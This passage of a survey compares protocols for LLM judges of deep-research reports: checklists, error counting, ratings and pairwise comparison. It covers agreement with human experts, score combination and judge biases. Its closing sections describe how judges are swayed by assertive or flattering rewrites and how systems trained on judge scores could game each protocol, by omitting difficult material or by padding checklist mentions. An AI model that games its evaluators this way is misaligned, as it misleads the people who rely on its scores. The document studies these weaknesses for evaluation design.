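An expert first answered the checklist items for presentation and coverage alone, then read the verdicts and reasons of three judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) and chose the best judge. The expert could also choose two judges jointly, declare a tie or reject all three. This was a sensible way to pick judges, and it is why DeepEval doesn't use Claude.

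Counting the pair as correct whenever either judge matches the expert is a generous way to measure accuracy. A checklist item has only two possible answers, so when GPT-5 and Gemini disagree, one of them must match the expert. The pair fails only if both are wrong. On the presentation items, the expert sided with Gemini 95.0% of the time and with GPT-5 85.0% of the time. If those figures include items where the expert sided with both, the expert sided with both on 95.0 + 85.0 − 98.3 = 81.7% of items and with only one on 16.6%. The two judges would then agree on 83.4% of items, very close to the 83.6% that Wang and colleagues report.

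When the two judges disagree, DeepEval gives the report half a point because it can't determine which one the expert would side with. Its average error per item is then 1.7% + 16.6% / 2 = 10%, compared with 5% for Gemini alone. By this measure, adding the second judge made the presentation scores worse. The perfect result for coverage has the same limitation, since GPT-5 and Gemini agreed on 89.4% of coverage items and about one item in ten therefore gets half a point, whichever answer is right.

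The results for depth are easier to interpret when the judges were unanimous, which happened in 78.8% of comparisons. The expert independently reached the same verdict in 38 of 40 such cases, though these were probably the easier comparisons. When the judges were divided, the expert preferred GPT-5's or Gemini's verdict in 37 of 40 cases (92.5%), but this again counts a match with either judge as a success. Wang and colleagues report that percentage as the agreement rate for depth as a whole.

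For the two error-counting criteria, the expert checked only the errors that the judges had listed. The results therefore measure precision, and nobody counted the errors that the judges missed. Judges can miss many errors even when their precision is high. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), LLM judges looked for facts that the researchers had removed from clinical notes. One of the best set-ups found 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. If half of the notes had an omission, about 90% of its warnings would be correct, even though it would miss about three quarters of the omissions. Contradictions may be easier to spot than omissions, so DeepEval's judges may miss a smaller share.

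Wang and colleagues add that the final scores should agree with people even better than the lists do, since the score drops only after every second error. This doesn't follow, because a false alarm is less likely to change the score than under a penalty for every error, but the change is twice as large when it happens. If all eight of B's contradictions are on the list, one false alarm lowers the score from 60 to 50. If the judge lists only seven, the same false alarm has no effect.

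Wang and colleagues also report little about the protocols they didn't choose. They narrowed the options in preliminary experiments and then compared only the chosen protocols with human judgments. They report that error counting agreed with people much better than direct ratings did, but they don't report, for example, how pairwise comparison performed on consistency or a checklist on depth. The study shows that the chosen protocols often gave verdicts that an expert accepted, but not that they were the best choice for each criterion.

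### Does granularity decide the protocol?

A developer can't choose a protocol from a criterion's granularity alone, because criteria in the same group use different protocols. In the report-level group, presentation is scored with a checklist and consistency by counting errors. The content-level group, which also includes depth and citation accuracy, uses a checklist for coverage and error counting for citation association.

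The groups are questionable too. Wang and colleagues class depth as content-level, although the judge has to consider the whole report to assess it. A finer division works better, with error counting for single claims, checklists for the task's requirements, and comparison for depth, which is a quality of the whole document. Consistency also fits this division if the unit is a pair of claims. Presentation is the exception because its checklist covers the whole document. Granularity is therefore a useful clue when choosing a protocol, but it doesn't explain why the protocol works.

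Research on computer code suggests that the protocol should also match the decision. *CriterAlign* (2026) used LLM judges to predict which of two programs people would prefer. When a judge scored each program separately on a set of criteria, it was right 47.5–50.3% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. Another method, which compared the two programs on each criterion, was right 61.8% of the time. The two methods also generated their criteria differently, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a developer who has to choose between two reports may do better with comparisons, even on a criterion that a checklist could handle.

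### Three questions for choosing a protocol

Three questions fit DeepEval's choices better than granularity does. They are an interpretation of those choices, and Wang and colleagues don't propose them:

1. Can someone list the requirements before reading the report, so that each needs only one answer? If so, use a checklist.
2. If not, can a reader point to each failure and count it? If so, count errors.
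3. If not, is there an absolute standard for judging a single report? If so, a rating with described levels may work. Otherwise, compare reports.

For coverage, the answer to the first question is yes, because the task states what the report must include. Nobody can list a report's contradictions in advance, but a reader can point to them, so consistency calls for error counting. Citation association does too. Its one requirement is known in advance, but it applies separately to every claim, and a single yes or no for the whole report would not distinguish one uncited claim from fifty. For depth, the answer to all three questions is no, because a missing insight has no location in the text and nobody has defined how deep an analysis should be.

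The questions also help explain a disagreement between two suites. DeepEval uses a checklist for presentation, whereas Wu and colleagues compare reports on nearly all of their readability criteria. Most of DeepEval's items are about references and formatting, which have definite rules, while those of Wu and colleagues are about how clear and efficient a report is to read. Granularity can't account for the difference, because presentation and readability both concern the whole document.

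The first question is easy to answer too quickly, because people can list a requirement in advance and still disagree about whether a report meets it. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), human and LLM judges agreed closely on items with factual answers but not on items that needed interpretation. On health questions, the LLM judges tended to overlook whether patients could afford or obtain the recommended care. An item such as "discusses the challenges sensibly" needs interpretation, so it belongs with the third question even though it could go on a checklist.

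All three questions assume that the judge can decide from the report alone. *DREAM* (2026), another evaluation suite for deep research, divides criteria partly by what the evaluator needs to judge them. A language model judges writing quality and the coverage of key information, an agent with external tools judges the reasoning, and a separate procedure retrieves evidence to check facts and citations. DeepEval also uses web access to check citation accuracy, but its judge assesses depth from the text and is told to disregard factual errors. A report with an excellent analysis of a false sales figure can therefore win on depth. Using tools to judge reasoning should help with this, but it costs more to run.

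The rule was made to fit six known choices, so its fit to them doesn't test it. A proper test would try every protocol on every criterion and check whether the questions predict which protocol agrees best with people.

Applying these questions to DeepEval's presentation checklist suggests that even one criterion may need several protocols. A yes-or-no item works well for checking that there is exactly one reference list. Grammar errors are better counted, for the reasons about length given earlier. Clear organisation has no fixed standard, so pairwise comparison would suit it better. An ordinary program can check for missing reference numbers and unmatched citations without a language model.

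## Whether mixing protocols beats using one

Choosing a protocol for each criterion makes an evaluation harder to build and its scores harder to combine, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the verdicts. Wu and colleagues tested this in CompareDR by running a mixed evaluation and several simpler ones on the same reports.

### How CompareDR divides its criteria

CompareDR has 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Six come from DeepResearch Bench, 22 from its successor, DeepResearch Bench II, and 12 from Sharma and colleagues' ResearchRubrics. Nine systems each wrote one report per task, 360 in all. Each task has 20 to 39 criteria. Language models drafted the criteria, mostly by adapting those of the source benchmarks, and people revised them before the evaluation began.

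For 776 of the criteria, the judge gives one report an anchored rating from 1 to 5. For the other 323, it compares two reports and picks one of five levels, from clearly worse to clearly better:

| Quality | Rated one report at a time | Judged by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (meeting the task's requirements) | 669 | 0 |
| Evidence | 106 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Synthesis (integrating the findings) | 0 | 67 |
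| Readability | 1 | 120 |

Wu and colleagues assigned each criterion to a protocol according to what the judge has to decide. One task is to assess Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. A judge needs to read only one report to check whether it states the population and assumptions behind its spending estimate. But one report may model total demand under several scenarios, while another divides older people into groups with different needs. Both approaches are reasonable, so the judge has to compare the reports to decide which is more useful.

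Before comparing two reports, GPT-5.5 maps the claims in each and how those claims support one another. For each criterion, it then finds the relevant passages in both reports and lists up to three important differences. It can also request a fact check before it compares the reports, once in each order. When judging readability, it skips the mapping and compares the complete reports directly.

### Agreement on 80 pairs of reports

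One member of the project team read 80 pairs of reports, two pairs per task, without knowing which systems had written them or what the judge had decided. For each pair, this reviewer chose the better report or declared a tie. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer:

| Method | Matching verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 69 of 80 | 86.25% |
| One direct comparison of the full reports | 67 of 80 | 83.75% |
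| Comparison criteria only | 66 of 80 | 82.5% |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 of 80 | 78.75% |
| Single-report criteria only | 62 of 80 | 77.5% |
| Each source benchmark's own protocol | 51 of 80 | 63.75% |

The mixed method beat direct comparison by only two pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the mixed method could be slightly worse. The direct prompt is also much simpler. The judge gives an overall preference and one for each of the five qualities, and the prompt includes a warning that length, confident wording and many citations don't make a report better. A developer who only wants to know which of two reports is better may get almost the same answer from this prompt at a much lower cost.

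Separate criteria may help more when the method is more elaborate. In *CriterAlign*, a judge that simply compared two computer programs agreed with people 60.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 66.3% with the full method, which compares the programs criterion by criterion and also gives the judge guidance drawn from its earlier disagreements with people. The criteria may therefore not account for the whole gain.

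The mixed method also did better than either half of its criteria alone, by three pairs and by seven. But the single-report criteria barely cover reasoning or readability, and the comparison criteria leave out responsiveness. Using only one half therefore drops some qualities as well as a protocol, and an evaluator that considers all five qualities should do better than one that considers only some. The comparison half also reused findings from the single-report half, so its 82.5% doesn't reflect comparison alone.

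The mixed method picked a winner in all seven pairs that the reviewer had called ties. On the other 73 pairs, it picked the wrong winner only four times. It declares a tie only when the two reports' total scores are less than one point apart on a 100-point scale, which will rarely happen when each total combines more than 20 judgments.

Macro-F1 makes this weakness easier to see because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels, "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". A method that finds no ties has an F1 of 0 for that label, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 66.7%. The mixed method reached 60.2%, direct comparison 59.6% and OpenRS 61.4%. The mixed method's higher agreement rate is a poor guide for a developer who needs to know when two systems are equally good.

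One reviewer is not enough to establish how many of the 11 mismatches were the judge's mistakes. Another reviewer might have agreed with the judge on some of them, particularly the ties.

### Changing the protocol and keeping the criteria

A second experiment separates the protocol from the criteria. Wu and colleagues took one report from each task and planned three revisions: one better, one worse and one equally good. An AI agent, Codex Astra, wrote the 120 revisions, and people confirmed that each turned out as planned. The edits changed the analysis, the wording of claims, the synthesis or the presentation, but largely kept the facts and topics.

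The mixed method then scored the originals and the revisions. For the alternative, Wu and colleagues rewrote all 323 comparison criteria as ratings from 1 to 5, so that the judge read each version alone. The ratings on the other 776 criteria were the same in both methods, and so was the judge, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. A revision counted as better if its total score exceeded the original's by more than a threshold, as worse if it fell short by more than the threshold, and otherwise as equal. One revision lacked a score from another method in the experiment, which left 119:

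| | Mixed | Ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| Better versions recognised | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Worse versions recognised | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equal versions recognised | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |
| Accuracy | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 64.2% | 37.8% |

Random guessing among the three labels would give a macro-F1 of about 33%, so the ratings did little better than chance. A likely reason is that the scale is too coarse. A report that scores 4 for clarity usually still deserves a 4 after a modest improvement, but a judge that compares the two versions can pick the clearer one.

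Wu and colleagues chose the thresholds (1.70 points for the mixed method and 3.34 for the ratings) that gave each method its highest macro-F1 on these same revisions. Both methods would probably do worse on new reports. But this tuning is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap, because both methods benefited from it.

The researchers also checked whether each method noticed a change in the particular quality that an edit was meant to affect. Some revisions counted towards two qualities, so there are 123 cases:

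| Quality | Cases | Mixed | Ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 56 | 57.1% | 48.2% |
| Readability | 25 | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Synthesis | 22 | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| Evidence | 18 | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Responsiveness | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The mixed method got 20 more cases right than the ratings did, and 15 of those were about readability. On the remaining 98 cases, the mixed method was right 49 times and the ratings 44 times, though the ratings were ahead by one case on the evidence criterion. The experiment therefore gives good support for judging readability by comparison, but only weak support for judging reasoning that way.

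The readability result is also the easiest to interpret, because the comparing judge had only the two reports. For reasoning and synthesis, it received a list of differences that the rating judge did not have, which might account for its small lead.

However, a revised report shares most of its text with the original, so the changes stand out when a judge sees the two together. Reports by two different systems may share almost no sentences, so the 84% is probably a better guide to choosing between two drafts of one report than between two systems.

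Wu and colleagues did not try the reverse, turning the 776 single-report criteria into comparisons. Their experiments show that a mixture can do much better than ratings alone, but not that it does better than comparing reports on every criterion.

### Why CompareDR and DeepEval disagree

DeepEval uses a checklist for presentation, whereas CompareDR compares reports on readability. DeepEval rejects anchored ratings for every criterion, but CompareDR uses them for most.

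The conflict over presentation is smaller than it looks, because most of DeepEval's items are about references and formatting. The revision test tested ratings from 1 to 5, not yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't settle which protocol is better for qualities both suites cover, such as clear organisation.

The disagreement about ratings is harder to explain, but part of the reason is that CompareDR's ratings are much narrower, with about 19 per task. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied broad ratings using 160 pairs of research reports of similar length. Judges that compared the two reports were right about 25 percentage points more often, on average, than judges that gave each report an overall score. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was right on 80.0% of pairs when comparing and 50.6% when scoring.

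The scores clustered at a few values, most often 80 and 85, so many pairs tied or came out in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues conclude that scoring needs very detailed criteria that a judge can verify. The correct answers in their experiment came from evaluations that already used detailed criteria, and people removed the cases they clearly disagreed with. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against broad scores, but little evidence about whether pairwise comparison beats a good checklist.

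Broad ratings may fail mostly because they produce ties. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested judges on pairs of short responses that made better or worse use of what a chatbot knew about its user. Ratings from 1 to 5 put 63.0% of the pairs in the right order and tied on 35.9%, leaving about 1% in the wrong order. Direct comparison was right 89.0% of the time. Averaging many narrow ratings breaks most such ties, which could explain why narrow ratings work better in CompareDR than one broad rating did in DeepEval. Averaging helps less when only a few criteria concern the quality that differs, and CompareDR has about three readability criteria per task.

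Newer judges could be another reason. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while CompareDR mainly uses GPT-5.5. In a small CompareDR pilot with narrow criteria, GPT-5.5 gave exactly the same rating again 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 87.5% of the time. The older model was almost as consistent, which suggests that the wording of the criteria matters more than the age of the judge. But a judge can repeat a wrong rating, so the pilot doesn't show how accurate either model was.

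The two teams also measured agreement differently. Wang and colleagues don't define their figure of less than 60%. Wu and colleagues never asked people to rate reports from 1 to 5, so they have no direct test of their judge's ratings. The closest they have is the result for responsiveness, which CompareDR judges only by ratings. The reviewer chose the more responsive report in each pair or called a tie, and the judge's ratings led to the same answer for 65.0% of pairs. Agreement was 78.75% for reasoning, 72.5% for synthesis and 67.5% for readability, which are judged entirely or almost entirely by comparison. Evidence, which uses both protocols, had the lowest agreement at 58.75%.

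CompareDR's high overall agreement therefore doesn't prove that its ratings are accurate. A developer who uses ratings should use many narrow ones and check a sample against human ratings on the same scale.

### Combining a pass rate, an error score and a win rate

Suppose an evaluator wants one overall score for each of the two electric vehicle reports. Report A scores 75 for coverage and 80 for consistency, and report B scores 100 and 60, so B has the higher average, 80 to 77.5. If A wins 70% of repeated comparisons on depth, and the win rates are averaged in as scores of 70 and 30, A leads 75 to 63.

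All three scores run from 0 to 100, but they have no common unit. One missed requirement out of eight lowers coverage by 12.5 points, and under DeepEval's table every two contradictions lower consistency by 10. In a simple average, one missing requirement therefore counts as much as two and a half contradictions, though nobody chose that weighting. Depth has no fixed equivalent in missed requirements or contradictions, because its score is a win rate, which depends on the opponent.

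DeepEval avoids this last problem by leaving depth out of its average. If we add the published depth win rates as a fifth score and give the baseline system 50%, Deerflow+ rises from third place to first with 71.0, ahead of Open Deep Research with 69.0 and GPT-5 with 64.1. With equal weights, the criterion whose scores vary most has the largest effect on the ranking. Here that would be depth, because the win rates range from 0% to 63.3% while the consistency scores range only from 57.4 to 76.5.

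But leaving depth out gives it a weight of zero, so readers who look only at DeepEval's average miss the quality on which the systems differ most.

CompareDR includes everything. Its ratings and its comparative scores (a report's expected score against its rivals) both run from 0 to 100. After averaging within each quality, the total is

total = 0.3 × responsiveness + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × insight + 0.2 × readability

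where insight is the average of reasoning and synthesis. OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research comes first with 83.08, just ahead of LongCat-DeepResearch with 82.62. LongCat is better on insight and ChatGPT on readability. If insight had a weight of 0.3 and readability 0.1, LongCat would lead by 84.0 to 83.3.

The two kinds of score still mean different things. A responsiveness score of 50 means that a report's ratings averaged 3 out of 5, while a comparative score of 50 means that the report was about as good as its rivals. In any comparison, the points one report gains come from the other, so comparative scores always average 50. The nine systems average 84.7 for responsiveness and 50.0 for reasoning, which is scored comparatively. If every system's reasoning improved equally, the reasoning scores would stay the same.

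A system's comparative score can also change when its own reports don't. Wu and colleagues published results for an earlier set of seven systems and for the final nine. Five systems have identical responsiveness scores in both sets, so their reports were probably the same, but their readability scores are 4 to 8 points lower in the larger set. Kimi's, for example, fell from 80.08 to 74.52. The larger set added two new systems and much more readable reports from LongCat, so the competition was stronger.

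The weights also understate how much the comparisons matter. Responsiveness has a weight of 0.3, but the gap between the best and worst systems is only 23 points, so it can shift the total by 7 points at most. Insight has a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 66 points, and can shift the total by 13. An evaluator who wants the weights to reflect each quality's importance should first rescale the scores to vary by similar amounts.

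Another option is to turn every result into a preference. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, we can work out which of two reports did better from the checklist items each passed, but we can't recover those items from a preference. For the electric vehicle reports, B would win on coverage, and A would win on the number of contradictions and on depth. A would therefore win by two criteria to one, however large B's lead on coverage was.

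*CriterAlign* has an LLM judge weigh the preferences on each criterion instead of counting them as votes, since a large gap in correctness may matter more than several small advantages in style. This is more flexible than using fixed weights, but a developer can't inspect the judge's weights or keep them constant across pairs.

Some requirements don't need to go into an average. Wu and colleagues mention DR-Arena, an earlier system that checks hard constraints and uses comparisons for softer qualities. A developer could similarly reject any report that misses an essential requirement and compare the rest. Someone would still have to decide which requirements are essential, but wouldn't have to decide how much depth makes up for missing one.

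### Giving comparisons an absolute scale

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with yes-or-no questions to give comparative scores an absolute meaning. The paper deals with search results. An LLM judge can tell which of two similar documents is more relevant to a query, but the best document for an obscure query may be less relevant than the tenth-best for an easy one. Bradley–Terry strengths can't show this, because they only describe differences within one query.

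The method has three steps:

1. For each query, the judge scores documents in groups of ten. A program turns these scores into preferences and estimates a Bradley–Terry strength, b, for each document.
2. The judge also answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, for all queries. They range from whether its topic is related to the query, which is easy to pass, to whether it treats the topic in depth.
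3. A program uses these answers to put all the strengths on one scale.

The last step uses item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. Such a model can compare students who took different exams, as long as the exams had some questions in common. Here the documents are the students and the five questions are the common part. The position of a document on the shared scale is

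s = τ × b + α

where τ and α are specific to the query. The probability that the document passes one of the questions is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (s − β)))

where β is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for every query. The program finds the values that best fit the judge's answers.

On one collection, the question of whether a document directly answers the query had β = 0.71 and γ = 1.16. Suppose two documents from different queries each have a strength of 1, and both queries have τ = 1. The first query has α = 1 because most of its documents passed many questions, and the second has α = −2 because most of its documents failed many. The documents' positions are then 2 and −1, and their chances of directly answering the query are 82% and 12%. Comparisons alone would have given them the same score. Because τ is always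 positive, the order of the documents within each query doesn't change.

Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against 7,080 grades from 46 people. For each query, they averaged the scores and the human grades of its documents. The correlation between these two averages across queries rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The people answered questions designed to resemble the judge's, which probably inflated the agreement.

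The same experiments compare the mixture with yes-or-no questions alone. Counting the questions that each document passed separated about as many pairs of search systems as the full method did, so the pairwise comparisons added little for that purpose. But the count left many documents tied. Three other LLM judges, but no people, compared the ten documents that each method ranked highest, without knowing which method had produced which list. On the queries where they had a preference, they chose the full method's list 80.6–98.8% of the time, depending on the judge and the collection.

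Schmidt and colleagues suggest that shared criteria could also calibrate comparisons in other fields. For research reports, a developer would need a few questions about depth that apply to every task, such as whether the report explains the cause of its main finding and whether it tests that explanation against another. CompareDR's criteria wouldn't work because they are specific to each task. Some questions should be easy and some hard, or they won't separate weak reports from strong ones. If the questions are vague, the judge's answers will be unreliable, and so will the scale.

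Even a well-calibrated depth score wouldn't show how many missing requirements a deeper analysis can make up for. Schmidt and colleagues describe a possible extension that keeps a separate calibrated score for each quality and ranks one candidate above another only if the first is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights but often produces no winner. Report B covers more of the task and report A has the deeper analysis, so neither would rank above the other.

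## How each protocol can be misled

A judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many reports, but a systematic preference for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone or being placed first in the prompt, does not. A developer who trains a system on the judge's scores may teach it to exploit that preference. Researchers disagree about which protocol is least prone to this problem. Pairwise comparison seems to be more vulnerable to style, but judging one document at a time also has biases, including a position bias of its own.

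### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style sways a judge's comparisons more than its ratings. They used three features irrelevant to the criterion the judge has to apply, which they call distractors: an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and flattery. A language model rewrote answers to add one of these, with instructions not to change any facts or figures, even wrong ones.

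The main experiment used MT-Bench, with answers by six chatbots to 80 questions. Each judge first chose between two original answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer, and the judge compared the pair again. If the rewritten answer now won, this counted as a flip. The researchers repeated the procedure with ratings, where the judge scored each answer alone from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). They ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results, so position bias is unlikely to explain the flips. The table gives the share of preferences that flipped, averaged over the three distractors:

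| Judge | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, about 35% of preferences flipped with pairwise comparisons and 9% with ratings. The three distractors worked about equally well, and the large judges were hardly more resistant than the small ones.

MT-Bench has no correct answers to check these preferences against, so Tripathi and colleagues also built a set of 400 tasks, each with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the correct result was a tie. Ratings tied in 85–93% of these cases, and comparisons in only 2–7%. When the assertive answer broke one or two rules, comparisons became much less accurate, while ratings stayed about as accurate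 as before.

The last experiment tested whether a chatbot could climb a leaderboard this way. The researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all six again. In the ranking based on comparisons, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The ranking based on ratings moved less, but it had seemed wrong from the start because it placed GPT-4, widely considered the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

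Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores for tasks such as following instructions or getting facts right. They advise against pairwise comparison when answers are close in quality, because a judge that has to choose will find a difference whether or not it matters.

### Does this apply to long reports?

These experiments are good evidence that style can sway a comparison, but weaker evidence that a developer should rate long reports one at a time, since all the texts were short chatbot answers. Tone might matter more in a long report, where the judge can't weigh every detail and may fall back on a general impression. It might also matter less, because two 10,000-word reports usually differ a great deal in substance.

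Ratings may also resist distractors partly because they are coarse. If a judge gave every answer a 4, no distractor could change its scores. Judges using ratings also missed most of the improvements in Wu and colleagues' revised reports. They did catch broken rules in the formatting tasks, so ratings aren't always this insensitive, but a broken formatting rule is much easier to identify than a slightly shallower analysis.

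Some of the flips may not have been mistakes, because o3-mini was newer than all six chatbots and its rewrites could have made some answers clearer as well as more assertive. A neutral rewrite by the same model would help separate the two effects.

In a research report, an assertive tone can be a fault. If a rewrite of a report on electric vehicles changes "sales may double" to "sales will double", it makes a stronger claim, and a judge that prefers the rewrite is rewarding overconfidence.

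The protocol that did well in Tripathi and colleagues' tests was a single rating of the whole answer, which Wang and colleagues rejected for long reports. Checklists and error counts also show the judge only one document, and they ask narrower questions, so they may resist distractors even better, but the tests didn't include either.

### Which report comes first

For long texts, Chen and colleagues measured position bias in LongJudgeBench by showing the judge each pair in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge picked the same position both times, which means it preferred a different text each time. The stories and other creative texts averaged about 3,500 tokens, and the systematic reviews of medical research about 4,800:

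| Judge | Creative writing | Systematic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that chose at random would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency rate of 78.7% on creative writing therefore shows a preference for one position, while GPT-5.2's 55.6% on the reviews could come mostly from guessing. Letting Qwen3-32B think before answering made it less consistent on both kinds of text. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Kimi-K2.6 agreed with people on only 56% of the creative-writing pairs.

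Wu and colleagues found much less position bias in CompareDR. In 6,783 judgments that GPT-5.5 made in both orders, the winner reversed in 6.49% of cases, and another 2.40% switched between a tie and a winner. The judge is newer, but its task is also easier, because the judge decides one narrow criterion at a time, usually using a list of differences that is the same in both orders.

That list seems to help a lot. In a pilot on ten tasks, Wu and colleagues tried three judges and counted how often each gave the same verdict (A, B or a tie) in both orders. For readability, the judge had no such list:

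| Judge | Content criteria | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 93.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 63.8% |

The judges were about equally stable on content, but their stability differed widely on readability. Gemini reversed its readability verdict 20 times, each time choosing whichever report came first. In the full evaluation, GPT-5.5's readability verdicts agreed 87.2% of the time, compared with 91.1% overall. This is awkward for CompareDR because readability is also where comparison had its clearest advantage over ratings.

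About half of the apparent position bias in the pilot could be ordinary inconsistency. GPT-5.5 changed 5.6% of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs twice in the same order, and 10.6% when the order was swapped.

### What averaging two orders repairs

Suppose a judge would score report A d points above report B if position had no effect, but adds b points to whichever report comes first. A's lead is then d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second. The average of the two leads is d, so averaging removes the bonus completely as long as it is the same in both orders.

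Averaging the two verdicts works best if the judge gives scores or probabilities, because opposite verdicts that only name a winner cancel out. If GPT-4o-mini named only winners on creative writing, nearly four in five pairs would end in a tie. The averaged results would be fair, but the developer couldn't tell from most of the comparisons which text was better.

Averaging over both orders can't remove a preference for a trait of the document itself, such as a confident tone or extra length, because the trait stays with the document when its position changes. In the distractor experiment, 35% of preferences flipped even after averaging. Circular preferences can also survive averaging, but this is a minor problem. In CompareDR, 34 of 11,305 groups of three reports (0.3%) still had one on some criterion.

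### Position bias with only one document

A judge that rates a single report by choosing from a list of described levels is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favour an option because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six open models on chatbot answers, stories and summaries. For a scale from 1 to 5, they listed the levels in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time.

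On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. A developer therefore has to measure a particular judge's bias before correcting for it.

Reducing the scale to two levels did not remove the bias. For five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five levels. With two levels, Gemma-3-27B picked its favoured position about 59% of the time (converted from the published measure of bias), compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. This matters for checklists, which also offer two options, although the judges chose between two descriptions of quality, which may be harder to tell apart than "met" and "not met".

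The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for scores on four or six criteria at once, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. Zhang and colleagues also found that a small judge was more lenient towards items early in a list. Together, these findings are a good reason to shuffle long checklists or split them up.

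Repeating the judgment with the options in a few random orders and averaging the scores can reduce the bias caused by option order. Xu and colleagues found that averaging brought scores closer to human ratings mainly for judges with a strong bias. Where it helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Carefully balanced orders were hardly better than random ones. Giving the judge two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, also reduced the bias by about a third.

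When a judge picked the best of four answers, averaging its scores over ten orders gave a different winner from the standard order on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties. A judge usually gives the same whole-number score when a prompt is repeated, but averaging over different orders can separate answers that had tied. That would explain why even the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B changed its choice on 21–38% of prompts.

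In error counting, a program calculates the score, so the judge can't be biased by the order in which possible scores are listed. But a judge that labels each error as minor, major or critical is still choosing from a list, and the order of those labels could bias it.

### Answers in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges for bias towards English, using questions from a multiple-choice test that exists in English and 14 other languages. For each question, the judge had to choose the better of two answers, one right and one wrong, with one in English and the other in another language. A judge was biased towards English if it chose correctly more often when the right answer was in English.

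Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, almost always favoured the language of the question. The researchers averaged both orders for every judge except GPT-5.1, so for the others this is another bias that swapping the order does not remove.

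Judges may prefer English because it is usually more predictable to them. Zhou and colleagues measured predictability and found that it explained only part of the preference. Language still mattered when answers were equally predictable, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

Many research benchmarks avoid this bias by having all systems answer a task in the same language. But judges were also less accurate when both answers were in an African language than when both were in a European one, and some were close to guessing on the African-language pairs. Scoring documents one at a time doesn't avoid the bias either, since earlier studies found that judges give lower scores to answers in less common languages. The answers in these pairwise tests were very short, and the judge had to reply with a single digit, so the size of the bias in long reports is unknown.

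Telling a judge to ignore a bias doesn't seem to help much. Zhou and colleagues told their judges to disregard the language, and Tripathi and colleagues told theirs to disregard length, but the biases remained. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the options, the average bias fell by only 1%.

### What each protocol rewards

So far we have treated the reports as fixed and assumed that only the judge could make mistakes. If a developer trains a system to get high scores, the system will also learn to do whatever the protocol accidentally rewards.

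Error counting rewards authors for leaving things out, because each new claim risks an error and can never add a point. An empty report has no errors and scores 100. An author can also raise the score by omitting only the difficult material. If report B's author deleted the chapters that contain six of its eight contradictions, its consistency score would rise from 60 to 90. Dividing the error count by length rewards padding instead.

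Checklists reward a report for mentioning every item, however briefly. Report A could gain 25 points by adding a sentence on each of its two missing requirements, if the judge accepted a mention as enough. Chen and colleagues describe a report that shows how easily this could happen. The user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst in a chemistry program, and the difficulty was the molecule's uncertain orientation. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, almost all of it on the program's syntax and other general topics, with only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 and people gave it 5.87.

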